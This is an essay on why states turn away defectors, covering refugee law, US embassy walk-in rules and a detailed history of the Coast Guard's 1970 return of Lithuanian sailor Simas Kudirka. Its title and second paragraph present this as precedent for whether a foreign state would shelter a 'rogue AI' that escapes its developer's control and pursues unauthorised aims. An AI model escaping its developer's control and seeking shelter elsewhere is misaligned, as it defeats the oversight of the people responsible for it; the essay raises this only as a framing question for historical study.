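# Why states turn away would-be defectors, and whether they would turn away a rogue AI

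## Defectors, asylum and the rules on turning people away

A defector is a person who leaves one state's service or control, without its permission, to place themselves under another. The state they leave is the origin state, and the state they ask for shelter is the host state. Soldiers, diplomats, scientists and spies have defected, many of the best-known during the Cold War. Host states have usually welcomed them, but not always. In 1970 the US Coast Guard returned Simas Kudirka, a Lithuanian sailor who had jumped onto an American cutter, to his Soviet ship. Officials in several countries have since turned away people who knew far more than he did.

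These refusals are also the nearest human precedent for whether a foreign state would shelter a rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside its developer's control and pursues aims the developer did not authorise. Any comparison has to separate what the law required of officials in the human cases from what they chose to do.

### Who counts as a defector

The US government's official definition of "defector" is narrower than the ordinary one. The National Security Council's directive *Exploitation of Soviet Defectors* (1950) limits the term to people who have escaped Soviet-bloc control, or who are already outside it and refuse to go back, and who are also "of special interest to the U. S. Government". The State Department's *Walk-In Guidance for 2009* (2009), a leaked cable to American embassies, repeats the special-interest condition almost word for word.

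Because of that condition, an escapee whom nobody in Washington wants doesn't count as a defector under the official definition. The wider definition is better for studying refusals, since the official one leaves many of them out.

A refugee is someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Many defectors are refugees, but a colonel who sells secrets for money and could have lived safely at home is probably not one. That could change if his superiors found out. The US National Security Council's *Statement of U.S. Policy on . . . Escapees and Refugees from Communist Areas*, adopted in March 1957, made "is not a defector" part of its definition of a refugee.

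A walk-in is someone who approaches a foreign mission or intelligence service uninvited, offering information or asking for protection. Some walk-ins want to leave their country immediately. Others are willing to go home, keep their jobs and pass on secrets from inside, and those who do are called agents in place. Intelligence services often prefer agents in place, because a defector's knowledge starts to go out of date on the day they leave, while an agent can keep answering new questions. A service may therefore ask a walk-in who wants to defect to return to their job instead. This can look like rejection to the walk-in, even though the service may be very interested in them.

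### What a defector is worth, and what one costs

In the 1950 directive, the National Security Council gave three grounds for special interest in a defector. He might bring new information or confirm old information, be useful in an agency's operations, or have value "in the psychological field", meaning as propaganda. The Council considered defectors who told the truth about Soviet life the best available "agents to destroy the communist myth of the Soviet paradise". Another motive, not on that list, is to deny the rival a defector's skills. A weapons engineer who has left no longer designs weapons for the rival, whatever he does afterwards.

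The United States also tried to induce defections. The Director of Central Intelligence's *The Defector Program Abroad* (1976) set out procedures for doing this and for handling the people who came.

Even so, officials saw drawbacks. In May 1956, according to minutes of the National Security Council (1956), President Eisenhower asked why anyone who had escaped communism would go back to it. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, replied that many Soviet defectors grew lonely in America, and that they were often unstable people who drank and made a considerable nuisance of themselves. He still thought the intelligence benefits were very considerable. Another participant, William Jackson, said the government had publicly taken so much credit for the original defections that each return embarrassed it. The following year the Council restricted propaganda use of defectors and escapees to cases "where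 a net advantage can be expected", and told officials to allow for the chance that the person would later go home.

The United States also worried about how many people would come. A staff paper attached to the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Soviet and Satellite Defectors* (1951) put the flow of refugees out of Eastern Europe at roughly 1,000 to 1,500 a month, and the cost of settling one family on farmland at $3,500 to $6,000 or more, not including the sea passage. In 1957 the National Security Council decided that the United States should not encourage large departures from communist countries other than the Soviet Union. It reasoned that the free world could not resettle everyone, and that discontented people did more to weaken communist control by staying where they were. At the height of the Cold War, then, the United States welcomed selected individuals but was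 cautious about large groups.

At the 1956 meeting of the National Security Council, Admiral Lewis Strauss warned that defectors would stop coming if word got about that the United States would not protect them from kidnap and forced return. This is an argument for protecting even a defector with nothing to offer. On this view, a refusal does harm mostly by deterring the next defector, who might be someone with more to offer, such as a cipher clerk.

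### Refugee law and the criminal charge

The main legal limit on refusal is in the 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol (UNHCR, *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees*). Article 33 bars states from expelling or returning a refugee "in any manner whatsoever" to a territory where their life or freedom would be threatened for one of the five reasons in the refugee definition. Lawyers call this duty non-refoulement, from the French verb for turning back.

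Non-refoulement under Article 33 does not oblige a state to grant asylum, a legal status that lets a person stay in a country because they would face persecution at home. The host may refuse to let the person settle and may send them to a safe third country, but it may not send them back. The article makes exceptions for a refugee whom the host has reasonable grounds to regard as a danger to its security, and for one whose final conviction for a particularly serious crime makes them a danger to the community.

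Article 1F goes further and excludes some people from the Convention altogether. The threshold is well short of a conviction. There need only be "serious reasons for considering" that the person has committed a war crime or a comparable international crime, has acted against the purposes of the United Nations, or has committed a serious non-political crime outside the host country before being admitted.

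For defectors the important word is "non-political". Defecting more or less consists of desertion, treason and leaving without permission, which a host state will tend to see as political offences, unlike embezzlement or murder. An origin state that wants someone back therefore has a reason to accuse them of an ordinary crime, whether or not they committed one. Even if the accusation would not convince a court, it gives a host government that wants to avoid a quarrel a respectable ground for handing the person over, and it makes the public less sympathetic to them.

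The State Department ordered American diplomats to pass such accusations on. In its *US Policy Concerning Sit-Ins by Would-Be Emigrants on US Diplomatic/Consular Premises* (1984), a draft telegram to posts in the Soviet bloc, officials asked for a description of any criminal charges "known or alleged to be pending", along with any history of hijacking or piracy. Some accusations are true; people have hijacked aircraft to defect. The host state has to tell true accusations from false ones, often quickly, while the origin state holds most of the evidence.

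A proven crime does not always allow a state to return someone either. Under the UN Convention against Torture, a state agrees not to return anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing they would face torture. That treaty has no equivalent of Article 1F, so it protects even murderers.

### Soil, ship and embassy

How much protection an asylum seeker gets depends heavily on where they are. Someone who has reached American soil can apply for asylum, and the United States accepts that its treaty duty applies there. The State Department's *Immunities of U.S. Representatives and Establishments Abroad* (2006), a chapter of the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, describes the duty as one that runs "within areas subject to jurisdiction of the United States". That includes an American ship in American waters, but a ship in a foreign harbour comes under the rules for foreign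 jurisdictions, where American policy is not to grant asylum. Whether the duty applies on the high seas is disputed. In 1993 the US Supreme Court held that Article 33 did not prevent the Coast Guard from returning Haitians it had intercepted there.

An embassy in the defector's own country is the hardest place to ask for asylum. An embassy is local territory that the local police may not enter, not foreign soil as people often suppose. A citizen who slips inside has not left their own country, so they do not meet the usual definition of a refugee. They also cannot apply for asylum under American law, which requires them to be in the United States or at its border. The embassy's protection more or less ends at the gate, and the government they are trying to escape controls every road to the airport.

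Some states, mostly in Latin America, get round this by recognising diplomatic asylum, asylum granted inside an embassy with the expectation of safe passage out. The United States does not recognise it. It offers temporary refuge instead, which is short-term physical protection with no promise of asylum. In the 2006 manual, the State Department reserved this for "extreme or exceptional circumstances" in which a person's life or safety is in danger, and gave pursuit by a mob as its example. But it also told officials never to refuse a request "arbitrarily or summarily". The armed services have had parallel rules since 1972; a later version is the Department of the Army's *AR 550–1* (2004).

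Short-term protection can last a long time if the origin state won't let the person leave. The Washington Diplomat's *Refuge or Refusal* (2012) recounts several such stays. Cardinal József Mindszenty entered the American mission in Budapest in 1956, as Soviet troops put down the Hungarian uprising, and left fifteen years later under a deal that the Vatican brokered. Seven Pentecostalists from Siberia pushed their way into the American embassy in Moscow in 1978 and lived in a basement room for about five years. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife Li Shuxian spent a year in the Beijing embassy after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989.

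None of these people had much intelligence value, and American officials feared that others would copy them. When Congress considered a bill in 1981 to help the Siberians, Thomas Simons of the State Department testified that the Soviet government would see a precedent for "very many people" to sit in embassies until they could leave the country directly. By the time of the 1984 draft, which followed a series of sit-ins by East Germans, the State Department wanted posts to persuade would-be emigrants who were in no danger to leave the premises within two hours.

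### The 2009 walk-in guidance

The fullest account of what an American embassy is supposed to do with someone who arrives unannounced is now an old one, a secret cable dated 18 November 2009. It went to every embassy and consulate under the name of Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, and WikiLeaks later published it. In the cable, "host country" means the country where the embassy is located, which for a local citizen is the origin state.

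Staff first search the visitor for weapons. They then copy the visitor's papers as early as they can, because walk-ins who have to wait may change their minds and leave. A security officer interviews the visitor and tries to establish their bona fides, meaning evidence that a volunteer is who they say they are and is not acting for the other side. In the cable, the State Department warned officers that the visitor might be mentally disturbed, someone selling or making up intelligence, a scout for terrorists, or a provocateur, meaning a false volunteer whom a hostile service sends to deceive, expose or embarrass the host. It also told them that genuine walk-ins may look nervous, so nervousness proves little. If the person seems credible and of interest, the intelligence agencies take over the case.

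Throughout, the post has to balance a list of considerations that the department did not rank:

- the security of the post and the safety of the individual
- the person's intelligence value and bona fides
- whether they need protection, and whether the local authorities or an international organisation could give it
- whether they should resettle abroad, and where that would be possible
- how much time there is, and what has to stay confidential

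The instructions on temporary refuge are more exact. A post may grant it only on "compelling evidence" of imminent physical danger or imminent danger of persecution. The post *should* grant refuge when the danger is immediate and exceptionally grave, such as death or serious injury. When the danger is imminent but less serious, the post *may* grant it after considering, among other things, whether staying would make matters worse for the person, whether they could leave unnoticed, and whether they have intelligence value to the United States.

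On paper, then, a person's usefulness counts only in the middle cases. Somebody facing death should get refuge even if they know nothing. But the State Department also said a post may never grant refuge when the person "simply" wants to immigrate or evade local criminal law, when refuge would put the post's security in jeopardy, or when the department instructs the post not to. The department's power to give that instruction has no stated limits, so it can override the other rules. The clause about criminal law means that the origin state's accusations can count against a person here as well as under Article 1F. Presumably "simply" is there to protect a person who faces both a criminal charge and real persecution, though an officer who has to decide at the gate may find it hard to tell the two apart.

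The drafters warned that refuge can increase the danger, because the longer a person stays, the more likely the local government is to find out and retaliate. In hostile countries the United States usually cannot guarantee safe passage out, so refuge may lead to a "protracted stalemate" in which the walk-in in effect lives at the post, causing lasting controversy and expense. Officers had to tell anyone seeking refuge that the post could not ensure their exit from the country, their later safety inside it or their entry to the United States. Where getting someone out of an unfriendly country was impractical, officers were advised to say that the United States would consider their case if they reached a friendlier one. That left the most dangerous part of the journey to the walk-in. Defectors in the official sense had a better route through parole, a discretionary permission to enter the United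 States without an ordinary visa, which the intelligence side of the embassy would arrange once Washington approved.

The secret 2009 cable has the same main rule as the 2006 Foreign Affairs Manual (no asylum at posts, refuge only in danger), but it is more explicit about the government's interests. It mentions intelligence value, which the manual's rules on refuge do not. The State Department expected new walk-in instructions every year, and the 2009 cable replaced one from 2008, so its details may well have changed. The department's *Referrals for Refugee Status* (2024), a later section of the manual, still directs missions to the same asylum rules and to "the most recent walk-in guidance cable". It also allows an embassy to refer a person to the American refugee programme, usually because of a significant humanitarian concern, a particular government interest or a close link to the United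 States. Referring someone who is still in their own country requires Washington's prior agreement, and the department concedes that the programme is often unsuitable for anyone in urgent need.

Defectors can no longer easily get around these rules with an ordinary visa. In April 2026 the State Department ordered consular officers to ask applicants for temporary visas whether they feared harm at home and to refuse those who said yes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New State Department rules would deny visas to those who fear returning* (2026).

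## Simas Kudirka and the cutter Vigilant, 1970

Simas Kudirka, a Lithuanian of about forty, was the radio operator on a Soviet fishing ship. He probably had little to tell an intelligence service, but he was in a good legal position. He asked for asylum on an American ship in American waters, two years after the United States accepted the duty of non-refoulement, and no foreign police stood between him and the shore. The Coast Guard gave him back to the Soviets the same night.

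Clyde Mann, a Marine colonel at the Naval War College, reconstructed the day almost minute by minute in *Asylum Denied* (1972). He worked from the investigations by the Coast Guard, the State Department and a House subcommittee, and from his own interviews with crew members. Lituanus' *Statement and transcriptions of conversations by Coast Guard officers* (1972) reprints from the House hearings the officers' own words in some of the critical calls.

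### The warning at 12:43

On 23 November 1970, the Coast Guard cutter Vigilant carried representatives of fishermen from New Bedford, Massachusetts, to a meeting with the Soviet fishing fleet, which the fishermen complained was taking too many flounder. William Gordon of the National Marine Fisheries Service and an interpreter, Alexis Obolensky, went with them. At 10:30 a.m. the cutter tied up beside the Sovietskaya Litva, a factory ship more than twice its length, about a mile off Martha's Vineyard. The cutter's captain, Commander Ralph Eustis, crossed over with the delegation for lunch, cognac and talks. The two crews stood at the rails and traded cigarettes and candy. When some of the Americans jokingly invited the Soviet sailors aboard, the sailors drew their fingers across their necks.

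At about 11 a.m. Kudirka caught the attention of one of the cutter's officers, Lieutenant Douglas Lundberg, looked over each shoulder and said "gestapo, gestapo". A little later he told Lieutenant Commander Paul Pakos, the second-in-command, that he would go with them, and that the water was "not too cold". Pakos concluded that Kudirka meant to escape by swimming. He told only the officers, ordered them not to encourage the man, and at 12:43 p.m. radioed the Coast Guard's district headquarters in Boston for advice. He put the chance of a defection at 80 percent. If nobody noticed the escape, he planned to call the delegation back on a pretext and leave.

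The Coast Guard therefore had more than three and a half hours' notice, and the cutter's officers already had a plan for getting Kudirka away.

### "If we get the defector"

Rear Admiral William Ellis, the district commander in Boston, was at home on sick leave, and his chief of staff, Captain Fletcher Brown, was acting in his place. Brown showed the message to the district's legal officer, who said that a defector should go to the State Department or the Immigration Service. Brown then telephoned Rear Admiral Robert Hammond, the head of operations at Coast Guard headquarters in Washington. They talked mostly about how hard the cutter's crew could compete with Soviet sailors to pull a swimmer out of the sea. They did not discuss what to do if the defector landed on the cutter's deck.

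At 1:20 p.m. Brown called Admiral Ellis. Ellis was worried because the Soviet ship had entered American waters by invitation, for talks that mattered to the fishing industry, and because Americans were still aboard it. "If we get the defector, we should give him back," he said. Ten minutes later Brown told a staff officer that they were going to return the man.

Ellis had no authority to decide this. The Commandant, who headed the Coast Guard, later wrote that Ellis had been outside the chain of command that day but had given advice "having the force of orders". Brown had the authority and could have ignored Ellis. Instead, he seems to have treated the sick admiral's opinion as final, and he went back to him for confirmation all afternoon and evening.

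Brown replied that the cutter should do nothing openly, get Eustis back on some pretext and, if the man went into the water, give the Soviets "every opportunity to recover" him. The reply took about two hours to arrive and did not mention the decision to return the man if he reached the deck.

Meanwhile, headquarters asked the State Department for guidance. Edward Killham, an official on the Soviet desk, first heard of the matter at 2:45 and gave his advice at 3:15. He too was thinking of a man in the water, and he said the cutter could carry out its usual search and rescue. He worried that the defection might be a Soviet provocation, and that there could be trouble if the man reached the cutter while Americans were still on the Soviet ship. He told the Coast Guard not to entice the man, and to notify the State Department once he was on the cutter, because the department could not advise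 further until then. He apparently did not know that the ships were in American waters. He did not tell the Coast Guard to keep a defector, and later explained that he could not imagine anyone returning one without asking first.

Brown had decided to do that nearly two hours before, and nobody in Washington knew. He spoke to headquarters again at 3:45 and 4:12, but nobody mentioned returning the man in either call. If Brown had mentioned it, Hammond or Killham would very probably have objected. Brown's own staff also had doubts. At a conference that ended just before 3:30, they agreed that the final decision should rest on guidance from the Commandant or the State Department. Brown told Ellis this, but Ellis said he had heard no new facts and would not change his mind.

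At about 2 p.m. Kudirka had thrown Lundberg a packet of cigarettes with a note inside, saying that he would come across when the conference ended and the American delegates returned to their ship. At 2:23 Eustis reported the note to Boston and asked for a small boat to stand by. The message had a high priority, but communications trouble delayed its arrival until 6:38. The note probably would not have changed Ellis's mind, since he heard much stronger evidence that evening and kept to his position. But it might have kept Brown in his office. At 4:12 Brown asked Hammond whether he should catch his usual transport home, and Hammond saw no reason why not. Brown left at 4:30, about ten minutes after Kudirka came aboard the cutter, without putting anyone in charge of the case.

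### On board

The talks ended shortly before 4 p.m. The cutter might have left soon afterward, but the Soviet fleet commander wanted to see it, and Eustis felt obliged to invite him and about a dozen officers aboard. They returned to their ship a few at a time in a net slung from a boom. While three of them were still on the cutter, Kudirka, on the Soviet ship, looked down at the cutter's foredeck as if to ask whether that was a good place to come aboard. Then he stared at Pakos, who shrugged. At about 4:20 Kudirka appeared on the cutter's bridge, hugged Pakos and called him "comrade". Pakos hid him in a toilet that the men on watch used.

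Eustis expected the United States to grant asylum and had not considered returning Kudirka. The Coast Guard had no regulation on asylum. But with Soviet officers on his flight deck, Eustis could no longer leave unnoticed. He tried to reach Brown, who was on his way home, and reached Ellis instead at 5:15.

In the transcript the radio operator introduces Ellis as "the district commander", so Eustis may well have thought he was getting orders from the man in charge. Ellis told him to make sure the Soviets knew where their sailor was. If they did nothing, the cutter could keep him, but "otherwise put him back". Ellis said this was "in the interest of not fouling up any of our arrangements" on fishing. He no longer mentioned the Americans on the Soviet ship, who seem to have been back on the cutter by then, since five minutes later Gordon and Obolensky were sitting in Eustis's cabin with four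 Soviets, who said nothing.

Eustis then talked to Kudirka for more than half an hour and was convinced he was sincere. At about 5:45 the Soviets indicated to the interpreter that they knew one of their crew was aboard the Vigilant.

After getting home, Brown spoke to Eustis at about 6:15 over a line so poor that both men kept repeating themselves. Eustis said the Soviets would probably leave if he told them to, though they would be very unhappy. He pointed out that they were in American waters, where "we have full jurisdiction of the situation". Brown agreed that the State Department would have to resolve it. He told Eustis to ask the Soviets to go back to their ship and to wait.

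Brown kept to that instruction for only about half an hour. If he had stuck to it, Kudirka would almost certainly have reached land. The State Department had asked to be told as soon as Kudirka was on board, but Brown told his duty officer to hold off calling Washington while he consulted Ellis. Ellis said that the cutter should return Kudirka if the Soviets asked for him, but not otherwise. Brown called the cutter back at 6:45 and passed this on as an order.

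For the next forty minutes Brown repeatedly insisted that the master of the Soviet ship must specifically request Kudirka's return, and he ordered Eustis to get "a positive answer" from the master. The Soviet officers had made it plain that they wanted Kudirka back but had not formally requested it, so in effect the Coast Guard solicited the request. Eustis warned that Kudirka's life was probably in jeopardy and that he would try to jump off the Soviet ship if he was sent back. Mader, in *Refugees*, a report for Time magazine that December, thought Eustis was deliberately misunderstanding his orders by this stage. That is possible, but so much of the conversation is garbled that Eustis may simply have misheard.

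Eustis twice told Boston that Kudirka was the Soviet ship's communications officer, which might have interested an intelligence service a little, but nobody on these calls asked how valuable he was. Brown asked how many Soviets were on the cutter, whether they had been invited, and how Kudirka had got aboard.

Eustis also offered to put Gordon on the line, but Brown replied that the fisheries agent had no responsibility in the matter. The fishing talks were the main reason for returning Kudirka, yet Gordon, the federal official who had come to conduct them, didn't think they required sending Kudirka back. Later that evening, Gordon and Obolensky urged Eustis to take Kudirka to the mainland and let the Soviets ask for him through diplomatic channels.

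At 7:30 Brown told Ellis that Eustis feared for Kudirka's life. Ellis said there was no reason for that fear because "They are not barbarians."

### Three thousand rubles

At 8 p.m. the Soviets handed over a letter from their captain, Vladimir Popov. Popov accused Kudirka of breaking into the captain's cabin, forcing the safe and taking 3,000 rubles before he jumped, and asked the Americans to find him and send him back. Mann writes that the Soviets often made false accusations of this kind to exploit the Refugee Convention's crime exclusion.

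The accusation of theft made no difference here. Nobody in the Coast Guard looked into it or gave it as a reason for returning Kudirka. When Eustis reported to Brown at about 8:20, neither mentioned a theft. Brown asked whether the master had requested Kudirka's return, Eustis said he had the request in writing, and Brown told him to proceed. When Kudirka emptied his pockets later that night, there were no rubles in them.

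In June 1894 an American captain handled such an accusation very differently. While his ship, the USS Bennington, was in a port in El Salvador, he took in seventeen people fleeing a revolution. The new government demanded them as common criminals, but he refused to surrender anyone without orders from the Secretary of the Navy. President Cleveland had those who stayed aboard taken to San Francisco for a hearing. The judge found that the alleged crimes were political and released all but one man. Cleveland then had to release him too, because the charge against him wasn't in the extradition request. This is roughly what Gordon and Obolensky wanted for Kudirka, who was in a better position than the Salvadorans because he was already in American waters.

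At 8:24 p.m., four hours after Kudirka jumped, Washington first heard that he was on the cutter. The call came only because the duty officer in Boston suggested it. The officer said that Kudirka had asked to stay but was being returned at the Soviet master's request. Within fifteen minutes the duty officer at headquarters had briefed the Commandant, the Commandant's deputy and Hammond. Hammond wrongly assumed both that the return was under way or already over and that Kudirka had gone willingly.

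At 8:45 Coast Guard headquarters called the State Department's operations center. The two duty officers on the call later disagreed about whether the Coast Guard had described the case as closed, and neither office's tape recorder had been running. The State Department did nothing for the time being.

### The message Eustis did not send

On the cutter, Eustis tried to talk Kudirka into going back. He thought he had succeeded, and Kudirka followed him to the captain's cabin, but when Kudirka saw the Soviet fleet commander there, he cried "no, no" and ran. At about 9 p.m. Eustis told the Soviets they could take him. They argued with Kudirka for half an hour but failed to persuade him. They did not want to use force, and asked Eustis to have his men do it. He refused. They then asked to telephone their embassy in Washington. The cutter's radioman got a line, but Eustis did not want the Soviets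 calling their embassy before his own superiors knew about it, so the line stayed open for about five minutes without anyone speaking.

This stalemate helped Kudirka. Neither side wanted to drag him off, and the longer he stayed, the more likely someone senior was to find out.

Pakos drafted a message recommending that the cutter sail with Kudirka on board and that the State Department decide what to do with him. It was addressed to Boston, with a copy to the Commandant. Eustis did not send it. He thought that copying the Commandant would go outside the chain of command, and he assumed that headquarters already knew the situation, but Hammond believed the matter was closed. The message would have given Washington its first clear notice that Kudirka was still on the cutter and refusing to leave. It might not have arrived in time, since two of the day's earlier messages had taken hours, but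 it was probably the best remaining chance of keeping him.

Eustis telephoned Brown at 10:14 with his main points written down. He said that the situation was tense and that returning the man would take force. Afterwards he could not remember whether he had got as far as recommending that they keep him. Brown replied, "You have your orders. You have no discretion. Use whatever force is necessary," and told him not to let an incident occur. Eustis took this as a direct order that he had to obey.

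Eustis himself decided to let the Soviets take Kudirka back, which Brown's order did not require. He feared the publicity if Coast Guardsmen dragged a defector back, and the effect on his crew. He also thought that if Kudirka went overboard and drowned, the Soviets might accuse the crew of letting him escape. The Commandant later criticized the decision, arguing that no captain should let foreigners exercise authority on a Coast Guard ship.

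### The return

Eustis told the Soviets, "He's all yours," and agreed to let three of their crewmen aboard. Five came, with a blanket, rope and a wad of what looked like socks for Kudirka's mouth. Kudirka asked for a knife to kill himself. At about 10:50, as they led him past the captain's cabin, he broke away and grabbed the doorknob. Robert Brieze, one of the New Bedford delegates and a refugee from Latvia, tried to push the Soviets off. Gordon told him there were orders and they must not interfere.

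Kudirka got loose again on the boat deck and swung over the side to the deck below. The Americans thought he had fallen between the ships, which were about three feet apart. Eustis ordered the cutter to pull away at once, and his crew cut two of the mooring lines with axes.

At about 11 p.m. the Vigilant was moving clear of the Sovietskaya Litva with Kudirka still on board and only a small party of Soviets there to take him back. The cutter had come out from port that morning in less than two hours. Eustis had orders to return Kudirka and at first believed he was in the water. But nobody seems to have considered keeping him once they knew he was still aboard. Two Coast Guardsmen grabbed Kudirka at the stern to stop him going over the rail, and the Soviets took him from them.

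One of the Soviets beat Kudirka's head against a steel handrail as they carried him up a ladder, and they tied a line around his neck. Ensign John Hughes stopped the beating several times by appealing to a Soviet officer who understood some English, but it started again whenever Hughes left. By 11:15 they had Kudirka bound in the blanket. Eustis came down and told Kudirka he was sorry.

At 11:30 Pakos telephoned Brown for permission to send everyone back in the cutter's own boat. Brown checked that the weather was all right and agreed. Also at 11:30, the State Department's duty officer for Soviet affairs called Coast Guard headquarters, woke the duty officer there and asked whether there was any news. He said there was none, though Kudirka was still tied up on the cutter.

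Ten minutes later the Soviets threw Kudirka into the boat. Boatswain's Mate Richard Maresca, who steered it, wrote in a statement reprinted in Lituanus that one of the Soviets sat on Kudirka's head and punched him all the way across. It is uncertain how badly they hurt him before he was back on the Soviet ship. None of the crewmen Mann interviewed had seen blood, but Brieze told the House subcommittee that he had seen it on Kudirka's face. According to Shub, a Washington Post correspondent, Kudirka said at his trial that Soviet sailors had beaten him until he was unconscious. He bore the American crew no grudge and recalled that they had given him warm clothes.

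### Did Kissinger want him sent back?

A rival explanation is that the decision to return Kudirka came from the White House. In 1970 President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were pursuing détente, a relaxation of tension with Moscow, and hoped for a summit and a nuclear arms agreement. RealClearWorld's *Human Rights and Détente* (2018) reports that a public affairs official in the Department of Transportation, which ran the Coast Guard, was heard saying that "Kissinger wanted him sent back" on the sidelines of an emergency meeting on Thanksgiving morning, three days after the incident. The official did not say whether he had heard this from the White House or was guessing.

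RealClearWorld concedes that there is no clear evidence of an order from the top, but offers two scenarios that it calls conjecture. In one, someone senior told Killham to let events run their course. In the other, someone at the State Department or the White House called the Coast Guard in Boston directly.

The timing counts against both. Ellis said at 1:20 p.m. that the man should go back, and Brown had made up his mind by 1:30. Killham did not hear about Kudirka until 2:45. Ellis also had his own reason, the fishing talks, which he gave in private and again over the radio. It is hard to rule out completely that a later call from Washington strengthened Brown's resolve before his final order at 10:14. But Mann, who worked from the investigation reports, records no such call, and Brown had been giving much the same orders since 6:45.

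RealClearWorld argues that an instruction from above would explain why the State Department never sent guidance, why Brown did not inform his superiors and why a Kissinger aide, Arthur Downey, passed nothing on. But there are more ordinary explanations. The State Department was waiting to hear that Kudirka was aboard, and by the time it did, he seemed to be on his way back already. Brown was deferring to Ellis. Downey said he did not pass on a State Department memo because the incident appeared to be over, which fits what the department's watch officer said he had understood. The article also gets basic facts wrong. It says Kudirka jumped in the late morning on the day before Thanksgiving, but he jumped on a Monday afternoon.

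The government's published papers also give the allegation little support. They appear in volume XIII of *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976*, and the State Department's *Index* to that volume lists the "Lithuanian defector incident" under documents 57, 63 to 66 and 74. The documents are numbered roughly by date. Documents 63 to 66 come after Nixon's press conference of 10 December, which was more than two weeks after the return, and the index lists all four under both Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They therefore belong to the diplomatic aftermath. A paper from that period could still refer back to an order, but RealClearWorld doesn't quote such a paper, though one would have strengthened its case.

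The RealClearWorld article quotes Kissinger's record of a conversation with Dobrynin on 22 December, which is apparently document 74. Dobrynin said that he could not understand the American performance. If the United States had given the sailor asylum, he would have had to protest, and the matter would have been "forgotten within 24 hours". He said Moscow was outraged because the Americans returned the man and then announced every day how concerned the president was. RealClearWorld takes this to imply that the decision had come from the highest level, but Dobrynin could just as easily have been complaining about a government that had blundered and was now embarrassed. The article also says that Dobrynin made these remarks to Nixon, while the index lists document 74 among Dobrynin's private talks with Kissinger.

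Kissinger denied the charge in his memoirs, writing that the affair "enraged Nixon and me" and was over before any high official knew of it. He had an obvious interest in denying it, so his telephone transcripts would be better evidence. The Richard Nixon Presidential Library's *Resources for Defectors/Kudirka Incident* lists a set that starts on the day of the incident, but RealClearWorld cites nothing from them. Until someone finds an order there, the charge is probably wrong, because it rests on one overheard remark by an official who may have been guessing.

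A weaker version of the allegation is that officials didn't need an order because they knew Kissinger disliked quarrels with Moscow over individuals. That might help explain the State Department's lack of urgency, but it doesn't explain Ellis's actions, because he was worried about the flounder fishery.

If Dobrynin was telling the truth, the Soviet Union would have made only a formal protest if the United States had kept Kudirka. He had some reason to exaggerate, since by then he was complaining about American publicity. Still, the behavior of the Soviet officers on the cutter fits his account. They sat quietly for hours, and Eustis believed they would have left without Kudirka if he had told them to.

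### Outcry, trial and release

The return caused far more trouble than the defection could have. The New York Times called it "surely one of the most disgraceful incidents ever to occur" on an American ship. People demonstrated in New York, Boston, Philadelphia, Cleveland and Chicago, and the United Nations refugee office complained. Nixon called the return outrageous and asked Kissinger whether "we dropped the ball on this". The State Department blamed the Coast Guard, whose Commandant admitted that his headquarters might well have insisted on clearer guidance from the State Department. A House subcommittee held eight days of hearings in December (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Attempted defection by Lithuanian seaman Simas Kudirka*, 1971). The Coast Guard reprimanded Ellis, Brown and Eustis, and the government wrote new rules for asylum requests.

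Kudirka was in solitary confinement in February 1971, when the press reported that he was in good health and living in a new apartment in Klaipėda, his home port. For a while the report allowed Americans to believe that he had come to no great harm. It also said, perhaps falsely, that Popov, the Soviet captain, had gone to a labour camp for failing to stop him.

His trial for betrayal of the motherland took place in Vilnius from 17 to 20 May 1971. The fullest account is *The Trial of Simas Kudirka, May 1971* (1971) in the Chronicle of Current Events, a journal that Soviet dissidents produced and circulated illegally. The Chronicle mentions no charge over the 3,000 rubles.

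Kudirka refused a defence lawyer, saying that an honest one would only get into trouble and a dishonest one would be a second prosecutor. He pleaded not guilty. He said that his motherland was Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940, and that he had not betrayed it. He spoke for more than four hours about the deportations to Siberia and the bodies of Lithuanian partisans lying in the marketplaces.

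He told the court that officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, had offered to reduce the charge to illegally crossing the border if he denounced Lithuanian nationalism and said that it had led him into treason. He refused. He had no secrets that the Soviet Union needed to recover, but the offer suggests that it valued a public recantation, which it could have used against other Lithuanians. The prosecutor asked for fifteen years, and the court gave him ten in a strict-regime labour camp and confiscated his property.

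His mother's birthplace helped get him out. Emerging Europe's *Jump for freedom* reports that her birth in New York came to light in 1973 and that the State Department took up the case. The American embassy in Moscow accepted that she was a citizen and issued her a passport. Kudirka's parents had not been married, so his supporters argued that he had American citizenship through her under the Nationality Act of 1940. If they were right, the Coast Guard had handed over an American citizen. Nobody on the cutter could have known this, and there is no sign that Kudirka knew it either.

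Members of Congress and Baltic communities in electorally important states also pressed for Kudirka's release, which the citizenship claim alone did not secure. Gerald Ford had taken an interest in the case before he became president in August 1974. On 12 August, RealClearWorld recounts, Kissinger warned him that the Soviets would turn down a formal proposal and offered to raise the case quietly with Dobrynin as a personal request. Rather than wait, Ford told Dobrynin two days later that he would consider Kudirka's release a personal favour.

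It worked within weeks. *Memo to the President from Henry A. Kissinger* (Kissinger, 1974) gives Dobrynin's answer of 4 September that Kudirka had been pardoned "because of the interest of the President" and was at home in Lithuania. Dobrynin said that Kudirka had not yet applied to emigrate because his family disagreed, but that the paperwork would take only a few days once he did. The Soviet message presented his release as a favour to a new president and did not mention American citizenship, so the citizenship claim probably mattered mainly on the American side. It gave the State Department a formal reason to act for a man it would otherwise have had to treat as a Soviet prisoner.

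Kudirka flew to New York on 5 November 1974, not quite four years after he jumped onto the Vigilant. In 2002 he moved back to Lithuania, which was by then independent, and he died in 2023.

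## The rules written after Kudirka and the return of Miroslav Medvid, 1985

The Coast Guard's board of investigation blamed Captain Brown most for Kudirka's return. It recommended trying him by court-martial for dereliction of duty, because he had not kept the Commandant informed and had not held Kudirka while awaiting advice from someone with proper authority. The board proposed only a punitive letter of reprimand and early retirement for Admiral Ellis. The Commandant thought Ellis was no less responsible than Brown. Ellis had not disobeyed any orders, but he had stuck to his advice "firmly and even stubbornly" although he knew that senior staff disagreed. The Commandant therefore ordered charges against him too.

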